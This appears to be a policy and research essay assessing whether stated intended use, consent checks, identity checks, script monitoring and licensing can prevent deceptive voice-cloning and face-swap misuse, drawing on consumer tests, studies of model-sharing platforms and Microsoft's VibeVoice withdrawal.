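The business customer is a dubbing company that wants to clone a narrator's voice without paying him. The risk of a lawsuit and of losing other clients is just enough to deter it. Proposals for vetting this kind of customer often borrow from other fields. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that AI developers could ask for a statement of intended use and review it much as universities review dual-use biology, alongside identity checks like those at banks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI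 Chip Exports* (2026) would have providers of computing power compare a customer's declared use with official records of its line of business. It concedes that people can evade this check by setting up shell companies. A shell company with $5,000 in the bank has little to lose from a $200,000 penalty, so the threat would work only if the owner were personally liable.

The anonymous user can lose only an account that costs $10 to replace. Even if the service audited every user and caught every lie, the penalty would still be $10 against a gain of $2,000. A $10 penalty is too small to deter the fraud, so the service has to stop it before it succeeds, for example by blocking suspicious requests.

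Becker also discusses judges' common belief that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. In his model, this would mean offenders enjoy risk. If they do, rare audits with enormous penalties will deter them less than the simple formula suggests.

The chance of detection also depends on what the applicant declares, since a lie about motive is harder to expose than a lie about facts. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a paper on how AI agents get permission to act for people, argues that a system can only estimate intent because there is no ground truth to check it against. If an audit had a 2% chance of exposing a lie about motive, then at an audit rate of 25% the penalty would have to exceed 200 times the gain to deter the lie. Reviewers should therefore ask applicants to declare facts, such as whose voice they will copy and where the recording will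 appear.

### Later users and changed plans

All of these methods address an applicant who knows the truth and may want to hide it. They do little about the later users of an open-weight model, whose plans even a sincere developer doesn't know.

Suppose two developers publish equally capable voice models. One truthfully declares that her model is for use in film, and the other declares nothing. Each model attracts 100,000 users, of whom 1%, or 1,000, plan to deceive people. A perfect lie detector would confirm that the first developer was honest without changing that number. A penalty for false statements wouldn't apply to her because her statement was true.

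A developer's purpose can still affect who uses a model. A model designed for studios may need expensive hardware or hours of clean recordings, which would put off casual fraudsters. But a tester can observe those requirements directly, and the declaration then adds little.

A developer could instead screen people before letting them download the model. With the check described above, 10 of the 50 deceivers would get a copy, and any of them could pass it to the other 40. An honest user could also post it publicly. Stopping 80% of deceivers is a large improvement for a hosted service, but with a downloadable model, letting even one through may be enough to defeat the purpose of screening. If the results for different applicants are independent, the chance of stopping all 50 is about 1 in 70,000.

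Intent can also change after approval. A studio may go bankrupt and sell its account, or a comedian who cloned a politician's voice for a labeled sketch may decide to pass off a clip as real. If 2% of the 855 honest customers changed their plans within a year, they would add 17 deceivers, more than the 10 who got past the original check. A better check would not stop them, because they were telling the truth when they applied.

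The 2026 biology policy deals with this by requiring scientists to tell the funding agency if their research aims change, or if the people or institutions involved do. A hosted service could impose a similar duty and ask customers to renew their declarations, though someone who has turned to fraud is unlikely to report it. The service would probably learn more by watching for a sudden change in what the customer produces. Once a model has been downloaded, the developer can't impose that duty or monitor what the user produces.

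### What an uninformative declaration can still do

A declaration that fails to identify determined liars can still be worth collecting, partly because it removes the excuse of ignorance. A user who has declared that a speaker agreed to the cloning can hardly claim later that they did not know consent was necessary.

A declaration can also create liability. If the contract makes the statement a condition of access, the service can close the account if the statement is false, without first proving fraud. If a user declared that a narrator had agreed to have his voice cloned, the narrator can testify that he never did, so a court may not need to work out what the user had in mind. Liability makes lying riskier for anyone with a known name and something to lose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly argues that combining declared purposes with verified identities and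 auditable records would deter misuse of large-scale computing. Without the identities and records, it would be hard to hold anyone to their declaration.

Some people also dislike lying, even when they would gain from it. Farrell and Rabin observe that people lie less than game theory predicts, and cite a bargaining experiment in which participants who could talk to each other did better than the theoretical maximum for self-interested players. Economists have since included this reluctance in their models. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a 2009 paper by Kartik, assumes that misrepresenting the truth directly makes people worse off, which affects how much information they reveal.

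Suppose 20 of the 50 deceptive applicants are casual misusers, such as a student who wants to fake a teacher's voice as a prank, and they give up when the form asks them to state that the speaker has consented. The deceptive share falls from 5% to about 3.1%, with almost no burden on honest applicants. The other 30 make the false statement and get access. A service might reasonably keep the question because it deters casual misusers, but it would be wrong to treat a ticked box as evidence that a particular speaker has consented.

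### From the model to real services

If every applicant wants access and can make the same declaration without effort or risk, it follows logically that a reviewer can't use the declaration to tell them apart, however many of them are lying. This assumes that applicants know their own plans and lie whenever it benefits them. The more they depart from these assumptions, the more informative a simple declaration can be.

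The calculations about checks and penalties depend on numbers that economic theory can't supply. If the check stopped only 30% of deceivers instead of 80%, it would still refuse 95 honest applicants but stop just 15 deceptive ones, and about 3.9% of those admitted would be deceptive. That is worse than the simple question in the prank example, which refused nobody. To find out which figure is more accurate, someone has to submit false declarations to real services and count how many get through.

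## Tests of consent and identity checks at voice and face services

Consumer Reports, a US consumer organization, tried to clone one voice at six companies for *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025). It used existing audio of one of its employees, according to IT Brew (2025), so the speaker did not have to take part.

ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify only required users to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the legal right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI added a technical step.

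| Company | Evidence of consent, March 2025 | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | User's statement | $5 |
| Lovo | User's statement | Free |
| PlayHT | User's statement | Free |
| Speechify | User's statement | Free |
| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Free |
| Resemble AI | Audio recorded live | $1 |

Neither Resemble AI's nor Descript's technical safeguard was secure. The investigators got past Resemble AI's, although they did not find the resulting impersonation compelling, and they noted that someone could satisfy Descript's without the speaker's help. NBC still called Descript's safeguard "somewhat effective". NBC counted five services with easily bypassed safeguards, whereas Consumer Reports said that four had failed to take basic steps. The counts differ because only NBC's includes Resemble AI, which had a safeguard that could be bypassed.

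The four free services asked only for a name, an email address or both to open an account. Descript had a better consent step than ElevenLabs but, as a free service, knew almost nothing about its customers. ElevenLabs took a payment, which can usually be traced, but accepted the customer's word about consent.

The study shows that a false statement of consent would have worked at four leading services. The investigators used only one employee's voice, so the study does not show how often such a statement works across different voices and accounts. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes as a limitation that some companies did not respond to Consumer Reports. The study also didn't measure how often the two stricter services turned away honest customers.

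### Boxes that asked about purpose

Some services were already collecting declarations of purpose when Proof News reporters tried eight tools in June 2024 for *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent*. Lovo's users had to promise before cloning a voice that they would not use the results for "unlawful, deceitful, or detrimental intentions". ElevenLabs required users to affirm that they had no illegal or harmful purpose.

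Everyone who wanted a voice clone from Lovo had to tick the same box, and its wording is almost exactly the declaration that an exemption for non-deceptive models would rely on. Lovo also had a form for the speaker's contact details, but users could leave it blank.

Respeecher, which sells to film and game companies, was the exception among the eight. Customers had to say whose voice they wanted to use and for what purpose. The company said it required a mutually signed agreement for every clone and warned that the process could be costly. Proof News did not report sending Respeecher a false application, so its account does not show how well this stricter procedure detects false claims.

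### What has changed since the study

Speechify has made the clearest change. Developers who build on its voice-cloning interface used to supply the speaker's full name and email address as evidence of consent. Since September 23, 2026, Speechify has required the speaker to read out a phrase it issues (*Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*). It checks the words and refuses the request if the reader's voice does not match the sample. Speechify gave developers less than its usual 12 months' notice because it considered unchecked cloning a safety liability.

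The change came two months after the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which described how testers had cloned a public figure's voice and made cloned voices read known scam scripts. The testers used Speechify's consumer products, but the new rule appears in its developer documentation, so it may not have fixed everything they found. Voices that customers cloned under the old rule also still work.

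In August 2026 Speechify's staff had to approve each cloned voice before a customer could use it with a new English model, according to the company's API notice. This stricter check lasted a few weeks, and then Speechify opened the model to every customer without individual approval. Human review is hard to sustain when customers expect a clone within seconds.

Fora Soft, a software company, reported in November 2026 that an instant voice clone from ElevenLabs requires the $6-a-month plan, while a professional clone requires the $22 plan and can only copy the customer's own voice. If the customer wants a professional clone of another person's voice, that person must create and verify it on their own account and then share it with the customer. Speakers have a limited number of verification attempts, and ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* tells those who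 use them all to wait 24 hours or ask support staff to look at the case.

The results for Lovo, PlayHT, Descript and Resemble AI are now 21 months old, and Speechify's example shows how quickly such results can go out of date. Newer evidence seems scarce. Senator Maggie Hassan still relied on the Proof News and Consumer Reports tests when she asked ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and Veed about their safeguards, in letters published in April (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Among other things, she asked whether customers had to explain why they wanted to clone a voice. ElevenLabs told Axios that it blocks clones of public figures and uses automated and human reviews, while the other three companies did not immediately comment (*Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026).

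### How a live consent reading works

The most detailed account of a current check comes from a small developer, PatientDesk AI. In *Alania-2*, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) describe the Turkish voice system their company sells. Like ElevenLabs, it offers instant and professional clones. An instant clone copies the voice in a recording of 3 to 30 seconds. A professional clone is made by training the model further on one to five minutes of speech, and it resembles the speaker more closely.

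For a professional clone, the owner of the voice must be present:

1. The service picks a random sentence from about three million combinations. The sentence expires after 15 minutes, so an old recording is unlikely to contain it.
2. The speaker reads the sentence aloud in a web browser.
3. Speech-recognition software transcribes the reading and checks that the words are right.
4. A speaker encoder, the kind of network that voice cloning itself uses, turns the reading and the uploaded recordings into lists of numbers and compares them.
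5. If they are similar enough, the service trains the clone.

The usual measure of similarity between two such lists, *a* and *b*, is the cosine of the angle between them:

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

A score *s* near 1 means the voices are very similar. The service picks a threshold *t* and accepts the speaker if *s* is at least *t*. Any threshold leads to two kinds of error. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine speakers who score below *t*, and the false acceptance rate is the share of other people who score at or above it. Raising *t* keeps out more impostors but also more genuine speakers.

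Saygili and colleagues set *t* at 0.45. In their test, this setting rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of comparisons between different people. At those rates, the check would turn away about five of every 1,000 rightful owners and let through four or five of every 1,000 people who claim someone else's voice but read the sentence in their own.

These rates are uncertain because the test had only 13 speakers, who provided 84 comparisons of a person with themselves and 2,460 between different people. A false acceptance rate of 0.45% is about 11 of the 2,460. Thirteen people form only 78 pairs, so one or two pairs with similar voices could account for all 11. The false rejection rate presumably comes from a fitted curve. It can't be a simple count, because a single rejection in 84 would already be 1.2%. Even no rejections in 84 independent comparisons would be compatible with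 a true rate of up to about 3.5%.

The error rates are also weak evidence of how well the checks stop determined impostors, because they come from comparing people who were speaking normally, not imitating someone else. Developers grade voice clones with similarity scores from speaker verification, as Sun and colleagues note, so cloning models improve on the same measure the check uses. A match shows that two recordings sound alike, but not that a living person gave consent.

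Some genuine speakers will fail the voice check more often than others. A patient with ALS, for example, may want a clone made from recordings that predate her illness. If her voice has changed a lot since then, a live reading may not match the recordings, and the service could refuse to clone her own voice. A sample of thirteen volunteers is too small to show how common this would be. Access to human review, which ElevenLabs offers, would help her more than a small improvement in the average error rate.

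Alania-2's instant clones do not require the live reading. For these clones, Saygili and colleagues admit, "only the user's statement of consent stands in the way of misuse". The service keeps a record of that statement, which might help in a later dispute, but a fraudster who needs a voice for one short phone call can still use an instant clone. PatientDesk AI plans to add live verification to instant clones. It does not yet watermark its audio, and its only rule on the voices of public figures is that they must consent.

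The company limits the check's effect on privacy by asking for separate consent to the voice comparison and never storing the resulting numbers. It deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training. But a service that stores no voice data can't recognize the voice of an impostor who returns under another name.

*Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), from the AI model host Hugging Face, suggests a simpler design. The speaker reads a new sentence that states consent and names the cloning model, followed by an unrelated one with a wider range of sounds. The system then makes the clone from that same recording, so there is no second voice to compare. Hugging Face says the design is "not foolproof". In its demonstration, the user can then make the voice say anything. The spoken consent covers the use of a voice with a named model, but does not specify the words or the audience.

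### Faces

A face service can run a similar check with a camera. The person turns their head or reads out some numbers, and software tests whether a live person is present (a liveness check) and whether the face matches the uploaded pictures.

OpenAI built consent and identity checks into its Sora video app, launched in September 2025. People who wanted to appear in generated videos first recorded themselves. They could then choose who else could use their likeness, and could see and remove the resulting videos. Within days, Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, said it had passed the identity check while posing as well-known people.

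Face checks at financial companies have failed too. Hong Kong police said in February 2024 that criminals with stolen identity cards had used deepfakes to fool facial recognition on at least 20 occasions. Neither Reality Defender's test nor the police figure gives a failure rate, because the number of unsuccessful attempts is unknown.

Face swapping raises a problem that voice cloning does not, because two people appear in the result. A camera check can confirm that the person whose face is copied is present, but it does not protect the person in the target video, whose body and movements will appear under someone else's face. An actor in a pornographic film may object to the swap as strongly as the person whose face is added.

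Sora's other controls may be more useful than its camera check for finding deceptive uses. A person who can see every video made with their face will recognize a false one sooner than a reviewer who has never met them. This works only inside the app, and it protects the person depicted rather than the audience. If that person wants to deceive the audience, nobody with access to the controls has a reason to complain.

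### Consent without honesty, and honesty without consent

Suppose a live consent check worked perfectly. It would still give the wrong answer about deception in two of these four cases.

| Use of a cloned voice | Speaker agreed | Listeners deceived | Result of a perfect consent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient speaks through a copy of her own voice | Yes | No | Allowed |
| A salesman's clone phones customers, who think he is on the line | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
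| A comedian publishes a labeled parody of a minister | No | No | Blocked |
| A caller imitates a pensioner's grandson | No | Yes | Blocked |

The result of a consent check depends only on whether the speaker agreed. The check is worth having because people should have a say in who copies their voice. But when the salesman passes, the result gives no information about what his customers believe.

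Some honest research clones voices without consent. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) studied how reliably software can trace a clone back to a particular voice actor. The researcher cloned the voices of professional actors who had not agreed to it, in order to measure harms that unauthorized cloning could cause them. The clones stayed inside the project. The researcher judged this proportionate but did not consider the ethical tension resolved. The work did not require an ethics board's review because it fell outside the definition of human-subjects research.

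*HEAR Who Said What* (2026) produced cloned speech from existing collections of recordings. The licenses allowed research, but the team did not regard them as consent to make people say new things, and it did not ask the speakers. It therefore offers the synthetic audio only for approved, non-commercial research, under an agreement that forbids impersonation and deceptive use. This replaces the speakers' consent with a promise from researchers about how they will use the audio. The promise is stronger than Lovo's checkbox because the researchers are identified and need approval, but the team can't watch what they do with the files.

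A service can use an identity check to find out who a customer is, or at least whose documents the customer holds, but a fraudster with a clean record and a genuine passport would pass.

### Reading the scripts

The words a customer wants a voice to say are much better evidence of purpose than a five-second voice sample. An urgent request for bail money in a young man's voice, for example, suggests fraud. A hosted service can also detect patterns, such as one script repeated with 200 different first names.

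In 2024 few services seemed to use this evidence. For *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, ran 240 tests in which it asked six tools to generate false statements in politicians' voices, including bomb threats and claims of election fraud. About 80% of the tests produced convincing audio. ElevenLabs blocked the American and British politicians but cloned the continental European ones, according to OPB's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024). The service checked whose voice was being cloned but not what the voice said. A blocked-voices list of that kind also stops a labeled parody, and it does not protect a private citizen who is not on it.

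Script checks also have limits. A radio play about a grandparent scam contains the same lines as the scam, and so does a bank's training course for its staff. A service cannot tell from the script whether listeners will know that the voice is synthetic. A careful fraudster can also write something bland, such as "It's me, call me back on this number". Blocking familiar scam phrases will probably catch lazy fraudsters, but also stop some legitimate scripts. In the letters to ElevenLabs and Lovo, Hassan asked how often the companies test and update any lists of prohibited terms. This is the right question because scammers can change their wording.

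Live voice conversion is harder to monitor because it changes a speaker's voice during a conversation, with no script to read beforehand. A provider looking for fraud would have to listen to the call.

People who depend on these tools lose a lot of privacy when providers check their scripts. If a patient speaks through a cloned voice on a company's servers, checking her scripts means processing everything she says aloud, including what she tells her doctor and her husband. Automated checks are less intrusive than human ones, but a person often reviews what they flag. PatientDesk AI designed Alania-2 partly for telephone assistants, and its tests included messages like those a clinic might send. A provider that monitored such messages for fraud would also process medical information about people who are not its customers.

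Many of Speechify's customers are companies whose own users create the audio, so blocking an account over one abuser could cut off everyone who uses the same app. Speechify now lets these companies attach an anonymous identifier for each end user to their requests, so it can limit or block one person without learning who they are. The identifier is optional, and if a company leaves it out, its honest users could still lose access when the whole account is blocked.

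In the public replies to Hassan's letters, no company gave figures showing how often such blocks are mistaken. As with the screening of applicants, even a fairly accurate filter could flag more honest customers than fraudsters. Hassan asked how many violations ElevenLabs and Lovo caught before producing a nonconsensual clone and how many they caught only afterward. The answers would be strong evidence of whether monitoring prevents harm or mostly documents it. Judging the monitoring would also require a count of wrongly blocked customers, which the letters did not request.

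Evidence of purpose is clearest once someone has heard the clip. A victim can report what the caller claimed and what the victim believed. The provider can then try to trace the audio. When Proof News ran a clip from ElevenLabs' own service through the company's detector, the detector gave a 98% certainty that the clip came from there. Speechify offers a public tool that checks for its watermark. Neither tool detects deception, but combined with the victim's account and the provider's records, they could link a deceptive call to the customer who made it, though the money may be gone by then.

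### What a small hands-on test can show

A researcher could test some consent and identity checks in an afternoon, using the voices of colleagues who have agreed. One successful false declaration would prove that a service sometimes accepts them, but the researcher could learn little from a handful of attempts about how often this happens.

If a service accepts all ten of the researcher's false declarations, and the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, the true acceptance rate is at least 74%, with 95% confidence. That is enough to call the check weak. If the service refuses all ten, the researcher can conclude only that the true rate is below about 26%, with the same confidence, so one false declaration in five might still get through.

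Researchers' attempts to get past these checks are rarely independent of one another, because a service that catches the first may watch the account more closely. Researchers may also be less skilled than professional fraudsters and less willing to use stolen documents. A refusal therefore shows that the service blocked the method the researcher tried, but it is weaker evidence that the service would block a fraudster.

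To find out whether declared purpose matters, a tester could submit the same voice sample several times from comparable accounts and change only the stated purpose. The tester might write "film dubbing" on one request, "prank calls" on another, and leave the purpose blank on a third. If the service treats all the requests alike, the statement has no effect on access. If it refuses only the "prank calls" request, it is acting on the statement, but the tester still won't know whether it would catch a prankster who wrote "film dubbing".

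Most small tests also stop once the clone exists. A service may accept a dubious customer and catch them later by reading their scripts, which a test of the sign-up page would miss. To test the script check, researchers would have to generate suspicious audio, with either the company's permission or strict limits on where the files could go. They would also need honest customers with unusual scripts, such as crime novelists, to learn how many the service blocks by mistake.

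## What happened after models were released for a stated purpose

Most developers who publish a voice or face model state a harmless purpose, and many of them probably mean it. Records of how other people used the models are incomplete, but one developer reported that people had ignored its stated purpose.

### VibeVoice

On August 25, 2025, Microsoft openly released VibeVoice, a model that turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech by as many as four speakers. The user supplies a sample of each voice. *VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggested podcasts and audiobooks as uses, warned about impersonation and fraud, and said the model was for research and development only.

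Microsoft's model card was more specific. In a surviving copy, *VibeVoice 1.5B*, the company rules out imitating a real person without "explicit, recorded consent", whether for satire, advertising or ransom. But Microsoft also released the model under the MIT License, which lets people use, alter, sell and pass on copies for almost any purpose. Someone who read only the license would not have known about the restrictions.

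Besides stating a purpose for VibeVoice, Microsoft had the model add an audible notice and a digital watermark to each recording, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's VibeVoice is a new AI podcast model*. These could help a listener or an investigator recognize the audio as synthetic, but they did not limit whose voice a user could copy.

On September 5, eleven days after the release, Microsoft removed the code. It had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent", according to the release log in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). In a copy of the documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, the words "Disabled due to widespread misuse" replace the installation instructions. Neither text includes a number or an example, so outsiders can't tell whether the misuse was mostly fraud, harassment or celebrity jokes.

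The withdrawal was partial. Microsoft disabled its download of the larger version, but its *VibeVoice-1.5B* page still listed the smaller version's files about a year after the release. In Peng and colleagues' tests on long conversations, the larger version matched the sample voice more closely, scoring 0.692 for similarity against 0.548 for the smaller one. Copies of the larger version survived because people had already downloaded it and the license let them share it. *RVCBench* (2026), a test of how well cloning models perform on poor recordings, still included VibeVoice in February 2026.

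Microsoft returned to speech generation on December 3, 2025, with a smaller model that starts producing speech within about 300 milliseconds. This time it supplied the voices itself, in an encoded form. Microsoft (2025) said it did this to reduce the risk of deepfakes and keep the delay short, and told users who wanted a custom voice to contact its team. According to a copy of the later model card, *VibeVoice*, Microsoft also removed the component that users would need to encode a voice of their own.

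Microsoft declared in both August and December that its release was for research and development only, but it changed what a stranger could do with the download. Users now had to request custom voices, which gives the company a chance to find out who is asking and whose voice they want. In January 2026 it also openly released a speech-recognition model from the same family, which transcribes speech but doesn't copy voices.

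The remedy hinders some research. A researcher who studies how cloning fails for people with unusual accents can't do that work with preset voices, and has to persuade Microsoft or use another model. A skilled engineer may also be able to rebuild what Microsoft removed. But the new version stops a casual user from cloning a celebrity's voice from a recorded interview, and nobody has to judge that user's motives.

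### Voice systems that developers held back

Other companies decided to limit access before any public release. In 2023 Meta described Voicebox, a model that could imitate a voice from a two-second sample, and withheld the model and its code because of the risk of misuse. In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, which needed 15 seconds of audio, and offered it only to a small group of partners. Later that year Microsoft researchers described VALL-E 2 as purely a research project and said they had no plans to offer it to the public.

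Microsoft described both VALL-E 2 and VibeVoice as research, but it withheld VALL-E 2 and published VibeVoice. An outsider could not have predicted from the stated purpose alone which model people would be able to download.

Microsoft sells voice cloning through a hosted service called personal voice. Customers must qualify under its Limited Access policy, and the service watermarks the output. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* cited both safeguards as current in July 2026. PatientDesk AI, a smaller company, similarly keeps the weights of its Turkish system private, and the speech that Saygili and colleagues released with their paper uses only invented voices.

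Withholding a model prevents less misuse if people can download a similar one, as they could by 2025. Peng and colleagues compared the smaller VibeVoice model with other systems on about 1,000 short English recordings. Seed-TTS, which ByteDance had kept closed, scored 0.762 for voice similarity. MaskGCT, an open model, scored 0.714, and VibeVoice scored 0.689. In Chinese, the gap between Seed-TTS and MaskGCT was smaller, at about 0.02.

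In a separate listening test of long conversations, 24 people rated the larger VibeVoice model 3.75 out of 5 for overall preference, compared with 3.38 for a commercial ElevenLabs model and 3.65 for one of Google's. VibeVoice's developers ran the test with only eight scripts, and their model's lead over Google's was small relative to the spread of the ratings. Even so, the open model was at least competitive with the paid services.

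Open releases have continued. In April 2026 the developers of a model that can clone a voice without extra training published it for "academic research purposes". Their report, *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026), urges others to consider consent checks, watermarks and limits on deployment before putting such a model into a product. A careful company might follow this advice, but it does not cover a fraudster who runs the model at home.

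Withholding Voicebox or Voice Engine therefore probably delayed public access to voice cloning, perhaps by a year or two, but did not prevent it. The delay had some value because banks and families could use it to learn that a familiar voice on the phone is weak evidence of who is calling.

Open voice-cloning models already existed when Microsoft released VibeVoice in August 2025, yet within eleven days Microsoft had found enough misuse to withdraw its code. This casts some doubt on the argument that one more open model makes no difference, but Microsoft's account does not establish how much harm the release added. People may have switched from older tools, in which case it added little. Or VibeVoice may have attracted people who had not used those tools, because it was easier to use and better known.

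### Models made to depict one person

The largest body of evidence concerns images. *Deepfakes on Demand*, by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, counted downloadable image models that people had adapted to depict a particular real person. These models generate a whole picture from a written description, so they are not strictly face-swap systems, but they also put a real person's face into a scene that never happened.

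Most of these models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. According to the guides and descriptions that the Oxford team read, someone can make an add-on from 20 photographs in about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Whoever made the add-on, not the company that released the original model (such as Stable Diffusion or Flux), chose the person depicted.

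The team first searched Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted women, one a man and two groups. Most of the subjects were actresses and musicians, but the full set also included people with modest online followings, one of whom had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. The models came from 2,804 accounts. One account uploaded 975 of them, while about half of the accounts uploaded just one each.

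The team hand-labeled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. More than 2,000 were designed to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those depicted women. The release of Flux in August 2024 seems to have accelerated the trend. By December, 44% of the new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people.

The number of models intended for sexual images is harder to determine. Civitai prohibited showing real people in any "mature or suggestive context", so uploaders had a reason to hide that purpose. Of the celebrity models, 14.5% were tagged "sexy", but only 77 were tagged "nude" and 46 "nsfw". In the hand-labeled set, about one in eight deepfake models also counted as sexual, usually because the person depicted worked in adult entertainment. One uploader stated in the description that they had trained the model on sexual images. Some uploaders asked people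 not to make sexual images but described no measures to prevent it.

These figures could be too high or too low. Someone might tag a model "sexy" without intending nudity, while a model with an innocent description might produce explicit images on request. The team generated no images, for ethical reasons, so it could not check what the models produced. Downloads also don't show how many images a person made or whether they showed them to anyone.

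The platforms' terms had little effect. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people represented, but the Oxford team found almost 200 deepfake models there and no mention of consent in any description. Civitai's rules applied to the pictures on the site and did not explicitly prohibit models of real people made without their consent, so an uploader could comply by choosing sample images that followed the rules. Enforcement was better where Civitai looked for violations itself. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child sexual abuse material, and the team found no models designed to produce photorealistic images of children.

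In *Monet*, a later study, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) covered more sites and looked directly at what uploaders advertise. They used 99 search terms, such as "nudify", to find image models on eight platforms, then used a language model to classify each one by its title, tags, description and sample pictures. They identified 23,947 models advertised for something that at least one major platform prohibits or restricts. About three-quarters were for nudity or sexual content, much of which is legal. Only 58, or about one in 400, were advertised for spam or deception, and 20 for political misinformation.

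This is the closest thing to a field test of gating, the version of the proposal that restricts only models with a stated deceptive purpose. On these platforms, such a rule would have caught a few dozen models and missed most of the 935 that Wang and colleagues classified as imitating real people. The search found only models that advertise a restricted use, so the count excludes uploaders who disguise their purpose. The study also left out voice models and tools that only edit existing pictures. Still, even among uploaders who openly advertise a restricted use, hardly any admit to deception.

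Descriptions are also unreliable because some developers deliberately put forbidden words in them so that stricter platforms would block anyone who tried to re-upload the model. A word that seems to admit a prohibited use may therefore be there to prevent re-uploading.

### Who developers thought was responsible

For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed contributors to one open-source deepfake project. The contributors drew on the free software movement's principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. Many also regarded the technology as neutral and its spread as inevitable, so they saw little they could do about harmful use. Widder and colleagues distinguish harm caused by flaws in the software from harm caused by people who misuse working software. Open development exposes the flaws to scrutiny but does little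 to prevent the misuse.

The study covers one community, and people who agree to discuss ethics with a researcher may be more thoughtful than those who decline. It still helps explain why a sincere statement of purpose may change so little. A developer who believes that only users are responsible can write "for film and research" in good faith and see no need to build in a limit.

The neutral-tool argument has become weaker since then. With the software of that period, the user usually chose the two people and trained the model. Someone who uploads a ready-made model of a particular actress has already chosen the target. Some developers now also do this work for money. Wang and colleagues traced one campaign of 668 models whose operators had completed 914 paid commissions. A developer who takes a commission usually knows what the customer asked for. The argument is still somewhat persuasive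 for general voice-cloning and face-swap models, because the user still supplies the voice or face.

### When the hosts changed their rules

In 2025, Civitai moved away from judging how models were used. That spring it stopped people from earning money on content with real people's likenesses and made that content harder to find, 404 Media reported. Until then it had also hosted paid requests for models of real people. It displayed a notice on some of those requests that allowed only "worksafe" images and non-commercial use, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026).

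In May Civitai banned models of real people altogether. The new rule, in a copy of its *Policy Update* (2025), covers any model or image of a real person. This excludes harmless models too, but a moderator no longer has to decide whether an uploader wants fan art or pornography, only whether the model depicts a real person.

Civitai adopted the rule because of outside pressure, not because it had found a better way to assess intent. It said it needed the rule to continue talks with payment companies, and it also cited new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Another site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

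Civitai left the models available to their uploaders for a short time before removing them, and users had already begun organizing to save them. 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on another site, about a seventh of the number the Oxford team had counted on Civitai. More of the models probably survived elsewhere, but a casual user would have had more trouble finding them.

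Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern across platforms. Other hosting sites had mirrored about 41% of the models in their study. About 12% were still accessible after their original platform banned them. When Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025, a mass migration followed the next day.

The difference between the two studies' counts does not show that the ban worked, because the researchers used different search terms. The Oxford team searched for a celebrity tag and counted 34,439 models of celebrities in 2024. Wang and colleagues searched for words associated with prohibited uses and counted 935 models of real people by May 2026. A model labeled only with an actress's name could easily appear in the first count and not in the second.

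### Licenses and data agreements

A developer can also write the purpose into a license or contract, which works best against companies. In July 2025 Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, prohibited the use of its models for sexually explicit content. Civitai responded by removing Stability AI's core models from its own hosted image generator (Civitai, *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change*, 2025). Someone with a copy of Stable Diffusion on a home computer could still use it to generate such content.

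Microsoft's response to the misuse of VibeVoice shows how hard it is to hold individuals to such terms. In its public notice, Microsoft mentions no action against the people who broke the terms. It withdrew the code from everyone, including researchers who had followed them. To enforce the terms against a single user, Microsoft would have had to find a clip, trace it to VibeVoice, identify the person who made it and establish that the speaker had not consented. The watermark could help only with tracing the clip to VibeVoice.

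Data agreements can be stricter because the owner decides who gets a copy. *HEAR Who Said What*, the August 2026 study that cloned voices from existing recordings without asking the speakers, used the clones to train and test software that works out who said what in a conversation. The team may publish its code, test procedures and notes that don't identify anyone, but it keeps the synthetic audio behind an application form. Applicants must give their name, institution and intended research use, and sign an agreement before they receive the audio.

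The agreement prohibits deception, passing the audio on, trying to identify the speakers, and using the cloned voices in products. The team can revoke access if someone breaks these terms. If a speaker asks to be removed, the team will delete their clips from later versions. It has also removed the speakers' names.

Declared intent offers some protection here, because a reviewer can compare the stated project with the applicant's institution and earlier publications. But much of the protection comes from providing finished clips instead of a model that can generate any speech. Neither revoking access nor a speaker's removal request deletes copies that people have already saved. The arrangement is too new to have a record of enforcement.

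The agreement also can't limit people's ability to clone voices. The HEAR team made its audio with existing cloning models, VoxCPM2 and IndexTTS 2, and anyone refused access to the clips could make similar ones. The restrictions still protect the speakers by reducing the chance that fake recordings of their voices will circulate under a university's name.

*VIPBench* (2026) tests whether software judges voices as human listeners do. Its creators cloned the voices of 100 public figures from public recordings, under a protocol from an ethics review board, and released the benchmark. They withheld guidance on making clones that listeners more readily accept. Although an ethics board could assess the creators' own purpose, they decided what to withhold by considering what it would help other people do.

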